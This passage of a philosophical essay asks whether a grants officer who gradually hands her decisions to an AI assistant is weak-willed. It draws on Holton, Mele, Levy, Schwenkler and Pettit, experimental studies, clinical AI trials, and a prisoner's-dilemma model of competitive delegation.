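In both experiments, each kind of violation raised the ratings, and the ratings for violating only a judgment and violating only a resolution did not differ significantly. This counts against Holton's original claim. May and Holton think it also counts against Mele's view that either violation is sufficient, because one violation should then have scored nearly as high as two. They conclude that weakness of will is a cluster concept, with several features that each make people more likely to apply the term. The ordering of the cases supports them better than the absolute scores do. Carl's double violation only reached the midpoint of the scale, so how strongly people agree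 seems to depend a lot on the story.

Judgments of weakness of will depend partly on whether the action is bad. In a third experiment, with 117 students, a character called Phil resolves to stay in and read, then gives in and goes out with friends. Ratings of his weakness of will were about half a point higher when the friends were going to pick fights with immigrant children than when they were going to watch a film. *Non-Psychological Weakness of Will*, by Doucet and Turri, reports a similar effect for consequences. When a student went to a party before a test, participants were more confident that he was weak-willed if he failed than if he got full marks. So people might call Nadia weak-willed if the AI's grants turned out badly and hesitate if they turned out well, even if her state of mind had been the same.

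Later studies partly support both Mele and Holton. According to Doucet and Turri, James Beebe found that violating either a judgment or a resolution is enough for people to call something weakness of will, as Mele had said. But Beebe also found, in experiments published in 2013, that people consider how reasonable the abandoned resolution and the later action were, which fits Holton's definition. Rosas, Bermúdez and Gutiérrez Cabrera, in *Is a Bad Will a Weak Will?*, gave 710 students one of eight versions of a story about a man who could pay for his friend's life-saving treatment or let her die and inherit her savings. They also gave the students a short test of whether they check their first intuitions. Only breaking a resolution mattered to the more reflective students. The others responded to the morality of the action, and slightly to whether the man had gone against his judgment. This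 partly supports Holton, although it rests on a single, rather lurid story.

Holton has withdrawn his claim about how people ordinarily use the phrase "weakness of will". In their paper, he and May write that he "should have known better", and according to the acknowledgments, Holton made that criticism himself. The experiments don't challenge the difference between the two failings. They depend on it, since participants could hardly have rated the violations separately if nobody could tell them apart.

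### Is a broken resolution only a failed defence against akrasia?

*Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) accepts the distinction but draws on Aristotle to argue that akrasia is the central failure of intentional agency. It treats what Holton describes as a secondary failure, an unsuccessful attempt to tackle akrasia. This is plausible for many resolutions. If Nadia resolved in January to read everything, she probably did so because she foresaw that by June she might know she should read and still not do it. The collapse of her resolution matters mainly because the resolution was a precaution against akrasia.

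But it does not fit Gabe, who had no judgment to protect. It is also hard to apply to people whose judgment changes when they drop their resolution. Jamie Swann, in unpublished work that Feldman discusses, proposed widening akrasia to cover anyone who either does not do what she judges best or does it for a reason other than that judgment. Someone who drops a resolution out of fear would then be akratic even if she happened to do what she thought best. Holton replies with the example of a man who resolves not to do anything stupid when drunk. Once drunk, he thinks the stupid thing is best and does it for that reason. He is not akratic even in Swann's wider sense, but he has still failed to keep his resolution.

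The drunk man's case seems decisive, and Nadia's could resemble it. If by December she sincerely thinks reading is pointless, she is not acting against her judgment. Her January resolution may then be the only sign that anything went wrong.

### Users who never resolved anything

Holton's account therefore suits a gradual handover well if the person made a resolution, but often she won't have. People make resolutions against temptations they foresee. Before Nadia had an assistant, she read the applications because nobody else was going to, so she had little reason to resolve to keep doing it. Someone who starts asking an AI for summaries also has little reason to resolve to keep the ranking for herself, because she doesn't yet expect to want to give it away. By the time she is tempted, she may already have partly given in. On Holton's account, someone who made no resolution can't be weak-willed,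 however much she hands over.

One could reply that failing to make a resolution is sometimes weak in itself. Jim Dixon, the hero of Kingsley Amis's novel *Lucky Jim*, has burned some things his superior lent him and knows he ought to confess. He doesn't resolve to confess because he knows he wouldn't keep the resolution. According to Feldman, Holton answers that Jim's general weakness of will explains his inaction, and considers this explanation sufficient. Feldman disagrees, because Jim may be weak only on this occasion, and because fear of breaking a resolution is not the same as breaking one. He adds the case of Marissa, who thinks it best to become a vegetarian, wants to, and knows she would succeed if she tried, but never tries, out of laziness or indifference. Feldman proposes that people like her are weak-willed too.

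Feldman's amendment would cover some AI users, but perhaps not the ones Holton's account misses. Marissa judges now that she should stop eating meat, so she is already akratic each time she eats it. A user who thinks every day that she should be writing her own reports, and could easily resolve to, is in the same position, and the first view already covers her. Most people who drift have no such judgment in mind, so the amendment does not apply to them.

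Doucet and Turri suggest that the fault is broader than dropping a resolution. They gave 65 people a story about Peter, who goes to a party instead of studying and fails a test. In one version he had committed himself to studying hard. In the other he had committed himself to never studying. Participants recognised that he had broken no commitment in the second version, but over 42 percent still agreed that he displayed weakness of will. In another experiment, 61 people rated the weakness of will of someone who "has never committed" to various things, from 1 (none at all) to 9 (an excessive amount). The average was 5.75 for familiar temptations such as drinking, overeating and not studying for exams, and 3.39 for things like learning chess or avoiding spicy food. Doucet and Turri conclude that self-control consists of keeping the commitments one has made and making those that one's long-term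 goals require.

A person can fail to make a commitment without any inner conflict, because she doesn't notice that she needs one. If Nadia wants to remain a good judge of community projects but never sets aside any applications to judge for herself, she has managed herself badly, even if she hasn't abandoned any plan. This looks more like a lack of foresight than weakness, and how blameworthy it is depends on what she could have foreseen. The first people to use these assistants had little experience to learn from, but someone who has watched three colleagues stop reading their own files has less excuse. Whether Nadia is at fault also depends on her goals. If she only wants the money to go to good projects, and the AI finds them, she may not have needed a resolution.

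Many users fall between these and the ones with a definite resolution. They have told themselves something like "I will always check it", which is a resolution only if they expect to be tempted not to check and intend to resist. Often it is a prediction, or a reassurance to a manager. If it is a resolution, it is a policy covering an open-ended series of occasions. Holton argues that a single lapse can be a weak-willed revision of such a policy, in reply to the objection that the lapse leaves the policy in place. In Feldman's version of the objection, Nancy resolves always to do her errands before lunch, but one day she is hungry and eats first. Holton answers that she has revised her resolution to "always, except today", and that the revision is weak-willed if the resolution was meant to withstand hunger.

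On that reading, a handover could consist of dozens of small revisions, which fits Nadia's year fairly well. But each exception might have been defensible on the evening she made it, and if so, it is hard to say which one was weak. The word "check" causes more trouble. In spring it meant reading the applications behind each summary, but by December it might mean looking down the list of winners for anything odd, and Nadia could still truthfully say that she has always checked. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* cites evidence from the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer that resolutions are far less effective without "implementation intentions". For giving up smoking, Holton takes this to mean choosing a particular point at which to stop. A resolution to read every first-time applicant in full before opening the AI's ranking would be easier to keep than "I will always check it", and Nadia would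 know when she had broken it.

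## The third view: temptation changes what people judge best

A person can break a resolution, know that she has broken it, and feel no regret. By December Nadia may remember January's resolution and think of it as a beginner's mistake. She approves the list without conflict because she thinks that is the best use of her evening. On the third view, this is because temptation changed her judgment about what is best, and she now acts on the new judgment. Holton calls this judgment shift.

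The view suits gradual handovers because it requires little of the person. Nadia need not have thought "I should be reading these" every evening, as she must have done to be akratic every evening, and she need not have resolved anything. She only needs to have once judged that she should read the applications, and then to have changed her judgment because of the prospect of free evenings rather than anything she learned about the AI. But what caused her new opinion is much harder to check than whether she holds it.

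### How a desire can change a verdict

*How Is Strength of Will Possible?* describes three things a strong desire can do once someone reopens a resolution. It can overwhelm her judgment, so that she acts akratically, against what she thinks best. It can corrupt her judgment, so that she does what she now thinks best but would not have thought best in a cooler moment. Or it can move her to act so quickly that she makes no judgment at all.

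Holton came to see corrupted judgment as the usual case. According to his online *Bibliography*, his 2004 article "Rational Resolve" argues from psychological findings that temptation leads people to revise their beliefs as well as their desires, and that these revisions are not necessarily irrational. For example, Nadia could not have known in January how dull the fortieth budget would be, but by June she knows. It is therefore unclear whether she should keep her resolution after her verdict has changed. Holton's answer relies on her not reconsidering the resolution, in which case her belief could change but has not yet done so.

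Schwenkler's *How Temptation Works* explains this change in judgment using the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it uncomfortable to think one thing and do another, and tend to adjust their thinking to fit what they do. In his example, someone who expects to have a second glass of wine would have to regard her own choice as stupid if she kept thinking the glass was a bad idea, so she comes to think it worth having. Similarly, Nadia may half know by five o'clock that she is going to approve the list. It is then more comfortable for her to think that she has sensibly stopped duplicating the AI's work than that she is neglecting her applicants.

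Holton thinks resolutions can prevent this because they combine an intention to do something with a further intention not to be deflected from it. Liberman objects in *Reconsidering Resolutions* that temptation can undermine the further intention too. If being tired in the evening can make reading seem pointless to Nadia, it can presumably make her rule against reopening the question seem pointless as well.

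### Waiting for the better reward

Some of the evidence comes from Walter Mischel's experiments with young children. His team told children that they could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait until an adult came in and get two. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* reports that children were much worse at waiting when they could see the two cookies than when the cookies were hidden, and just as bad when they could see the single one. Mischel had expected children to wait longer if something reminded them of what they were waiting for. Successful children covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap. Seeing the rewards did not make waiting harder if the experimenters encouraged the children to think of them as somehow unreal.

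Holton concludes that the sight of the cookies undermines resolve by making children reconsider. That may be right, but Mischel measured how long the children waited, not which choice they thought was better. A child who rang the bell to end the wait may still have thought that two cookies would have been better. The reward for waiting was also more of the same treat the child could have at once, so it is hard to tell thoughts about one reward from thoughts about the other.

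Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller came closer to measuring judgment. In three studies published in 1983, they gave 158 third-graders a choice between a reward they liked less now and one they liked more later. In the first study, children who had waited ten minutes with the preferred reward in front of them valued it less than they had at the start. In the second, only children who had initially valued the two rewards about equally showed this drop. In the third, children gave up soonest in the conditions that had produced the largest drops.

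Holton infers that thinking about the benefits of holding out can make people more likely to give in, because those benefits look smaller under temptation. This applies only when the rewards are close in value. When the reward for holding out seems much larger, thinking about it appears to strengthen resolve. So if Nadia thinks reading is only slightly better than going home, reminding herself at five o'clock that reading is fairer might make her more likely to go home. If she thinks she owes the applicants a reader and that her evening hardly matters, the same reminder should help her.

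The studies do not show a complete judgment shift. In his review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Joshua May points out that Karniol and Miller found that the children came to value the preferred treat less, but not that they came to rank it below the other one. Holton says people have typically reversed their ranking by the time they give in, but May replies that this does not follow from the data. This matters because a child who takes the other treat while still ranking the preferred one first, even by a smaller margin, is akratic.

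May also questions Holton's conclusion that judgment is not in control when people give in to temptation. If Nadia's judgment has shifted and she acts on the new one, her judgment still controls what she does. The judgment she formed in January, before she was tired, no longer does, and Holton needs a reason to treat that earlier judgment as authoritative.

### Levy's account of the shift

Neil Levy reaches a similar view from neuroscience. In the Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, an exchange among philosophers and psychologists, he describes Nessa, who says she ought to work on a paper tonight but watches Netflix instead. She acts voluntarily, and would have worked if someone had paid her to or if there had been less to watch. Levy suggests that she may have reported her judgment correctly when she said she ought to work, and that she changed her mind before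 she sat down.

Levy bases his account on drug addiction. Experiments by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues showed that certain dopamine signals in the brain respond to unexpected rewards, or to unexpected signs that a reward is coming, but not to rewards the animal already expects. Levy thinks the brain constantly tries to reduce errors in its predictions, and he treats such a signal as an error it needs to remove. If a person comes across a drug and her picture of the world is that she does not take drugs, she can remove the error by acting or by revising the picture. Often the easiest revision is to add an exception, so that she ought not to take drugs except when the day has been especially trying. Levy thinks something similar, with a weaker signal, may happen in ordinary temptation. For Nadia, the sign of a reward could be a notification that the AI has finished ranking the applications.

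Levy calls this extension "doubly speculative", because the evidence does not establish his account even for addiction. Holton regards addiction as the exception, a condition in which what people want differs from what they judge best. The two therefore agree about Nessa but disagree about addiction, from which Levy takes his mechanism. Levy has also lost confidence in his earlier appeal to willpower depletion, since a large attempt to replicate one of the crucial experiments failed.

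Levy adds that many apparent shifts in judgment may not be real. People often find out what they judge by noticing what they are inclined to say, and they may say what morality or prudence recommends and mistake that for their overall judgment. When Nadia said in January that she ought to read everything, she may have been reporting only what would be fairest to the applicants. If she never held the overall judgment, it can't have shifted. Levy doubts that introspection can reliably tell these cases apart, and thinks no single explanation covers them all.

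### A passing reversal and a lasting one

Temptation usually passes. A diner who orders dessert against her earlier plans may well want to skip it again the next day. A theory of handovers has to explain why Nadia's standards did not recover in the same way between rounds of grants.

Economists and psychologists describe passing reversals with discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. George Ainslie, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, has argued that people discount hyperbolically, which leads them to prefer smaller rewards that come sooner over larger ones that come later. A simple version of the formula is:

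value = amount / (1 + days of delay)

Suppose that approving the AI's list gives Nadia relief worth 4 on the evening itself. Reading the applications brings a benefit worth 10, but only four days later, when she can explain every award to the trustees. Her preference depends on when she compares the two:

| Days before the evening | Relief from approving | Benefit from reading | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
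| 5 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 10/10 = 1.00 | reading |
| 2 | 4/3 = 1.33 | 10/7 = 1.43 | reading |
| 1 | 4/2 = 2.00 | 10/6 = 1.67 | approving |
| 0 | 4/1 = 4.00 | 10/5 = 2.00 | approving |

The switch comes when 4/(1 + t) equals 10/(5 + t), where t is the number of days before the evening. This gives t = 5/3, or about 1.7 days. If Nadia instead discounted both rewards by the same fixed percentage per day, she would never switch. The later reward would always be discounted for four more days than the earlier one, so whichever looked better five days before would still look better on the evening.

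In this example the reversal is temporary. If someone asks Nadia the next morning about a grants evening thirty days away, relief is worth 4/31, or 0.13, and reading is worth 10/35, or 0.29. She prefers reading again and may regret the night before. She will prefer reading for most of every month and switch to preferring relief about forty hours before each grants evening.

The numbers represent preferences, and a person's preference can reverse while their judgment of what is best stays the same. Nora Heinzelmann points out in the Brains Blog exchange that standard discounting theory ties value, preference and choice so closely that it can't describe someone who chooses one thing while judging another to be better. The table therefore fits Nadia whether she acts against her better judgment once a month or her judgment shifts once a month and then returns.

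A lasting change requires a change in the amounts, which the formula leaves out. Suppose that after approving a few lists, Nadia starts to think that reading achieves less than she used to believe. If she now puts its benefit at 6 instead of 10, the switch comes seven days before the evening. At 5, it comes fifteen days before. At 4 or below, it disappears, and she prefers to approve the list however far ahead she looks. If someone asked her on a quiet Sunday what she really wanted, she would give the January answer had the reversal been temporary, and the December answer had it become permanent. In the permanent case, she would have no regrets and no reason to make a new resolution.

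Some evidence suggests that amounts can fall in this way. Heinzelmann notes that simple discounting does not explain why a child decides to wait for a second marshmallow and then gives up. As the wait shortens, the second marshmallow should become more valuable, so a child who was willing to start waiting should be even more willing to continue. Some researchers have responded with more complex models that include uncertainty or visceral impulses. Karniol and Miller's finding suggests instead that the child comes to value the prize itself less while waiting. But they observed this over ten minutes, and Nadia's new verdict would have to last for months.

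### How the new verdict could last

Excuses are the best-supported route from temptation to a changed judgment. As Cushman explains in *Rationalization is rational* (2019), people who rationalise act first, then concoct the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often adjust their real beliefs and desires to match. Holton's mechanism works before the act and Cushman's works after it, but in a monthly routine each could easily strengthen the other. Nadia approves a list because she is tired, tells herself that the AI reads budgets better than she does, and begins the next round already inclined to believe it. Many experiments show that people rationalise, but it is conjecture that an excuse becomes more convincing with each use, or that a year of excuses about an AI assistant adds up to a settled opinion.

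Cushman also argues that rationalising can be useful, because habits and instincts may contain information that a person has never put into words. Nadia's growing ease with the AI could partly reflect months of good choices. Her excuse might then be true, but she would have accepted it because she wanted to go home, and she wouldn't know whether it was true until she checked.

A second possibility is that Nadia loses the skill that would show her the AI's mistakes. Suppose it makes ten poor choices in every round. In spring, while she still reads widely, she catches eight. By autumn she is out of practice, sees only the close calls, and catches two. The AI now seems to her four times as reliable, although it has not changed. Her belief that reading adds little may even become true, because acting on it has weakened the skill that made her reading useful. This is conjecture too. To test it,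 researchers would need to follow people for months and compare their ability to find errors with their confidence in the system.

Nadia's standards could also move towards her behaviour. In the same Brains Blog exchange, the psychologist Agnes Moors writes that people who notice a mismatch between their situation and a goal can act to change the situation, change the goal, or reinterpret the situation so that it no longer conflicts with the goal. Their response depends on what they expect to gain from each option. In January, Nadia's goal was to know why each applicant had won or lost. If she finds in September that she doesn't know, she can start reading again, or she can decide that a grants officer's job is to make sure nobody has a reason to complain. The second option takes no time and ends the discomfort just as well. Moors's theory is about behaviour in general, so applying it to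 Nadia's standards is conjecture.

Levy advises people to prevent judgment shift by avoiding signs of reward. Supermarkets make such signs hard to avoid by putting sweets beside the tills. If Nadia's software shows the AI's recommendation at the top of every application, she faces the temptation before she starts reading.

### Failing with clear eyes

Judgment shift spares Nadia a bad conscience, but McIntyre thinks it is typically better to give in while staying clear about one's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that this can be "a modest accomplishment" under strong temptation.

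Her claim is especially persuasive when the same choice recurs. If Nadia gives in without changing her judgment, she still puts the benefit of reading at 10. She knows what she failed to do this month, and next month she can book a quiet morning for it or ask a colleague to share the load. If she rationalises, she loses the belief that would prompt her to do either. An excuse about a single dessert does little harm, but an excuse that removes the reason to try again affects every later choice.

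McIntyre says "typically", and there are exceptions. If the January standard was misguided, someone who knows she is breaking it still holds a mistaken view, while someone who talks herself out of it may end up with the better opinion by luck. Nadia's awareness that she is breaking the standard also does little to help the applicants if she feels guilty every month but never opens the folder.

Holton (2017), in *We don't torture*, argues that moral resolutions help people overcome the rationalisations that temptation produces. People typically frame these resolutions, he notes, in terms like "torture", "murder" and "theft". It is hard to steal something while sincerely believing that one is not stealing. Nadia resolved to "read" the applications, and she could more easily break that resolution while believing she was keeping it.

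### Breaking a decision without taking it back

John Schwenkler thinks philosophers have overlooked how people use that room. He describes deciding to finish a section of a paper before teaching at noon. He answers a few emails, fetches coffee, reads a chapter, drafts two paragraphs and deletes one, and reformats his bibliography. By noon he has written a paragraph and a footnote. He never decides to do something other than write. He justifies each distraction with a thought like "it's only a short break" or "it's just a way to clear your head", and each is compatible with getting the work done. Schwenkler calls this temptation to violation, as opposed to temptation to revise a decision.

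A person can fail to keep a decision without realizing it, because decisions rarely specify exactly what keeping them requires. Schwenkler adapts an example of Holton's in which Homer resolves to go for a run every day. A twenty-minute jog may count as a run on a busy day, but ten of them in a row may not, and Homer could not have listed all such cases in advance. He can therefore choose to run too little on many mornings while believing that he is keeping his resolution.

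The person usually thinks that what he is doing at the moment is perfectly appropriate, so this is not akrasia. It also differs from merely misjudging one's time, because a desire to avoid the task explains his choices. If Schwenkler had spent the morning marking essays, which he hates, because he mistakenly believed they were urgent, he would have failed to write but would not have given in to temptation.

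A sceptic might say that he secretly dropped the decision, or never made it. Schwenkler accepts that this happens, but thinks it can't explain every case. If someone outlines the section over breakfast, cancels appointments, closes the office door, catches himself wasting time and despairs at noon, he has behaved throughout like a person who intends to write.

If this is right, refusing to reconsider a resolution offers less protection than Holton hopes, because the person never reconsiders it. Bratman's remedy of anticipating regret has a similar problem, since a person who believes he is keeping his decision expects no regret. Schwenkler allows that some decisions are specific enough to avoid this problem, but many of people's larger aims can't be reduced to rules that specific.

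Nadia faces this sort of temptation many times during the year. She can tell herself that the AI only summarises, that she is just skipping the weak applications, or that it's only a first ranking and she still makes the awards. Temptation may well have corrupted her judgment, as Schwenkler grants it can, but it has changed her view of what her decision requires on a given evening without changing the decision itself. She still blocks out a reading week before every round. If a trustee asked her in December whether she had handed the awards over to an AI, she would sincerely say no, whereas the Nadia who has come to think reading pointless would say yes and defend it. If the trustee then pointed out that she had not opened any applications in this round, she would be dismayed, as Schwenkler was at noon.

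## The fourth view: people have good reason to hand decisions over

Nadia may also have done nothing wrong. Suppose she approves the AI's list in December because she tested the AI and found that it chooses better than she does. She is then acting on her judgment, which changed because she learned something. If she made a resolution in January, she dropped it for the same reason, not because she was tired.

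### Trust that rests on a test

Suppose Nadia takes 60 grants that the charity awarded before she joined. She reads the original applications without looking at what happened afterwards, and predicts which projects delivered what they promised. The AI does the same. They agree about 40 projects, so those can't show who is the better judge. They disagree about the other 20, and the AI is right about 15 of them. If the two were equally good, the AI would do at least that well only about 2 percent of the time. If it had been right about 12, the figure would be about 25 percent, and Nadia would have little reason to defer to it.

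Even if the AI gets 15 out of 20 right, Nadia learns nothing about whether it recognises good projects that the charity turned down, because all 60 projects won grants. And if she reads applications because she thinks applicants are owed a human reader, correct predictions don't affect that reason. But if she mainly wants the money to reach good projects, she has the kind of evidence that would lead a manager to let a new colleague work unsupervised.

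Some funders have handed over decisions in roughly this way. MIT Solve runs annual competitions for social projects, and its *Did AI Get It Right?* describes how it worked with two business schools to design and test a screening tool before using it. The tool estimated each application's chance of advancing and sorted the applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". Staff had to decide only on the last group. By autumn Nadia had a similar arrangement, reading only the close calls, but MIT Solve adopted its arrangement openly and after testing.

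### AI advice in clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI advice improves clinicians' decisions, using 39,849 patient visits at 15 Nairobi clinics run by the company Penda Health. Half of the clinicians had an AI tool that read their notes as they worked and warned them of likely mistakes. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

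A later randomised trial at Penda's clinics found better records but no clear benefit to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the records, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool, as were the odds for the treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients with the tool and 2.0 percent without it, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant.

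The clinicians in this trial did not simply give in to the tool. The experts also examined 1,000 of its most serious warnings and judged about 92 percent of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only about 20 percent of these cases and partly in another 57 percent.

Results from Nigeria are less encouraging. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received comments from an AI and could then revise the plan. They changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients, and most workers found the comments helpful. Academic physicians who read the plans preferred the revised ones, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. The workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, and they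 were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the examining physician's.

If Nadia had tested her assistant by comparing its written reasons with her own notes, she would have been in the position of the academic physicians, who had only the paperwork. Checking its predictions against the outcomes of real projects is more like examining the patient. The Kenyan results show that people who follow AI advice can make better decisions, at least as other experts judge them, but the Nigerian workers' satisfaction shows that people can like advice that helps very little.

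### Deferring without losing control

People routinely leave decisions to doctors and other experts. Drivers who have followed satellite navigation for years may no longer be able to use a paper map, but they still decide where to go, know whether they have arrived, and can ignore the directions if they want to stop for lunch.

Control over one's life seems to depend more on abilities like these than on doing each task oneself. Nadia could set the criteria for the grants, visit the funded projects every summer and stop using the AI if they disappointed her. She might then have more control over where the money goes than she had in January, when reading left her no time for visits. Losing a skill threatens her control mainly if she needs that skill to notice when the AI fails. If she can no longer tell a good community project from a bad one when she visits, she can't tell whether the AI is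 still choosing well.

### When competitors set the pace

A person can also have good reason to hand over decisions while thinking that the overall result is bad. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms that keep humans in charge fall behind their competitors. They also expect firms and workers to invest less in skills that AI seems likely to replace, which would make the replacement more necessary. The blogger thezvi stresses in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that none of this requires AI systems to disobey or even misunderstand their instructions. Rules requiring human oversight might not help much, because a reviewer who slows the process down risks losing the job.

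A small model shows why willpower wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose Nadia's charity competes with another for funders who reward speed. The table scores each outcome by how good Nadia and the other charity's grants officer think it is, with Nadia's score first:

| | The other officer reads | The other officer delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Nadia reads** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Nadia delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

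Nadia does better by delegating whatever the other officer does, and the same holds for the other officer. So both delegate and get 2 each, although both would prefer that they both read and get 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Nadia is not akratic, because she doesn't believe a better option is open to her. She would rather both officers read than both delegate, but she can't bring that about alone. Of her own two options, she judges delegating better, and she does it. Temptation hasn't shifted her judgment either, since she still thinks the result of both delegating is bad. If she had enough willpower to keep reading, she would lose her funding and the other charity would award the grants with AI.

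Flowerman (2024), in *Weakness of Political Will*, doubts that models like this explain why groups fail to act. The models assume perfectly rational players with clear preferences, but a country, for example, has many goals besides economic output, and its citizens disagree. Nadia's table is just as simplified. Some funders might prefer a charity that promises a human reader, in which case reading would no longer be the losing choice. Competition is therefore a good explanation only where the pressure is real, and it can also be a convenient excuse. If the funders would have given Nadia more time had she asked, she had a better option, and her will may have been weak after all.

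### Can a group be akratic?

Even if no individual is weak-willed, a group might be. Suppose a charity's board resolves to keep a person in charge of every award, but within two years an AI is making them all. In *Akrasia, collective and individual*, Pettit defines akrasia broadly, as an agent's failure to respond as its own judgments or intentions require when it could feasibly do so in normal conditions. He argues that a group can be akratic, but only if it is integrated enough to be an agent rather than a mere collection of people.

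Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, shows how such a group can reach a judgment that none of its members shares. His example is of workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund safety measures, and the same pattern could arise among Nadia's trustees. Suppose each trustee would keep a human reader only if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

| Trustee | Does the AI misjudge unusual projects? | Would a reader catch its mistakes? | Can the charity afford the hours? | Keep a reader? |
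|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If the trustees vote only on the last question, they unanimously drop the human reader. If they vote on each of the first three and accept what follows, they are committed to keeping the reader, because two out of three trustees say yes each time. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' views on every question or keep its own views consistent, but it can't guarantee both.

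Now suppose the board votes question by question and resolves to keep a reader. Trustee C, who controls the budget, thinks the charity can't afford one and never releases the money. The board has failed to do what it judged best, though C acted in good conscience. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Pettit likewise trace group akrasia to conflicts between acting for the group and acting for oneself.

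Silver (2024), in *Corporate Weakness of Will*, doubts that this is akrasia. When members act on their own motives, the group may be failing to respond to its own reasons, and Pettit's definition might even count compulsive behaviour as akratic. Silver thinks that companies more often act weakly through habit. He imagines a furniture company that promises to hire a more diverse staff but has made no progress after seven years, partly because its managers recruit much as they always did. A handover could easily happen this way. The charity's policy might say that a person reviews every award, while the staff, who barely remember the policy, approve the AI's list as they did last month.

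Flowerman also finds Pettit and List's account too narrow, and describes four points at which a political group's will can fail. The group may not commit itself to its basic aims, or it may misjudge its options. It may judge a policy best but never decide to adopt it, as when a minority in a legislature can block what the majority wants. Or it may adopt a policy and abandon it too readily, which is Holton's weakness of will applied to a group. Flowerman's example is the United States, which joined the Paris climate agreement, announced its withdrawal after an election and rejoined after another. A country that required human oversight of AI and repealed the rule after the next election might be weak-willed in the same way. But a new government can have good reasons to repeal a rule. For Flowerman, the repeal is unreasonable if it keeps the country from doing what it judges would best serve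 its basic aims.

It follows that humanity as a whole can't be akratic about AI, because it has no procedure for reaching a joint judgment or carrying one out. On these accounts, a board or a government can be. But Pettit's definition also requires that the group could have carried out its judgment. A government that could enforce human oversight but neglects to is therefore a better candidate for akrasia than one whose industries would collapse if it enforced oversight and other countries didn't.

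### Sensible steps to a transfer nobody chose

A critic can accept that Nadia was right at every step and still object to where she ended up. She decided many times that a particular task wasn't worth her evening, but she never agreed to let an AI award the grants. Good advice may have made the overall handover harder to notice. Each good list made the AI seem more reliable and her own judgment less worth using, so she practised less, which made the next handover more attractive. A poor assistant would have annoyed her into checking its work, but one that is usually right seldom gives her a reason to check. Unlike a map, which takes over only navigation, a general assistant can advise on almost any decision, so there is no obvious point at which the handover would stop.

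One person who noticed this pattern in their own use of an assistant gives about an 80 percent chance that successful delegation encourages more delegation and that good advice drives the process. They give perhaps a 40 percent chance that this leads to serious long-term disempowerment and not just to ordinary, useful saving of effort. The 80 percent estimate is based largely on what they observed in their own behavior over a week.

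Good advice can lead a sensible person to stop checking. Suppose a correct decision is worth 10 to Nadia and a wrong one is worth nothing. Reading an application always reveals the right answer but takes effort that she values at 2. Without the AI, guessing would be right half the time, so it is worth 5, while reading is worth 8. She therefore reads every application and makes no mistakes. Then she gets an AI that is right 90 percent of the time. Approving its choices unread is worth 9, so she stops reading, and one decision in ten is now wrong. Nadia is better off because she has her evenings back, but this leaves the applicants worse off. If the AI had been right only 75 percent of the time, approving its choices unread would have been worth 7.5, and she would have kept reading.

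This example assumes that reading takes the same effort however sure Nadia already is. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a model in which a fully rational person receives advice and then chooses how much to check. Checking takes more effort the more uncertainty it removes. They prove that advice never makes final decisions worse on average if there are only two possibilities, such as a good project and a bad one, but that it can if there are three. In their example, a patient may be severely ill, be at low risk, or have a condition that makes treatment harmful. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip tests that would have led to better decisions. Where this kind of harm is possible, making the advice more informative can first worsen decisions and then improve them.

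*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an earlier field experiment by Dell'Acqua, found a similar effect in recruiters. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse AI, who put in more time and effort.

But people don't always lose skill when they get good advice. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in which the tool's first response was a serious warning fell from 45 to 35 percent during the study, which suggests that the clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes. Some may only have learned to write more complete notes, since missing vital signs could trigger a warning. These clinicians made their own assessment before the tool commented, whereas Nadia's assistant ranks the applications before she has an opinion. She would keep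 more of her skill if she drafted her own shortlist first, at least for some applications.

The critic's argument shows that Nadia can agree to every step without having agreed to the whole arrangement, but it doesn't show that she is irrational. She could decide on the whole arrangement by asking herself whether she would appoint this system to award the grants if she were starting from nothing. If she thinks it over and says yes, she has now agreed to it, and most of the objection no longer applies.

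### Coming to like what is left

Her answer might still be suspect if the handover itself produced it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which people form when they unconsciously adjust what they want to what they can get. The title refers to the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Flowerman quotes Elster as saying that such preferences typically involve "down-grading the inaccessible options", and thinks this happened in American climate policy, where some proposals came to aim at keeping warming below 2 or 3°C once a limit of 1.5°C seemed politically out of reach.

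By December, reading may also be out of Nadia's reach, because she is out of practice and her funders have set their deadlines by the AI's speed. If she then says that reading never achieved much, she may think so because she can no longer do it well. In the judgment shift that Holton describes, a person comes to favour a tempting option that is within reach, whereas Nadia would be thinking less of an option because she has lost it. Her contentment would then be poor evidence that the handover was good for her or for the applicants.

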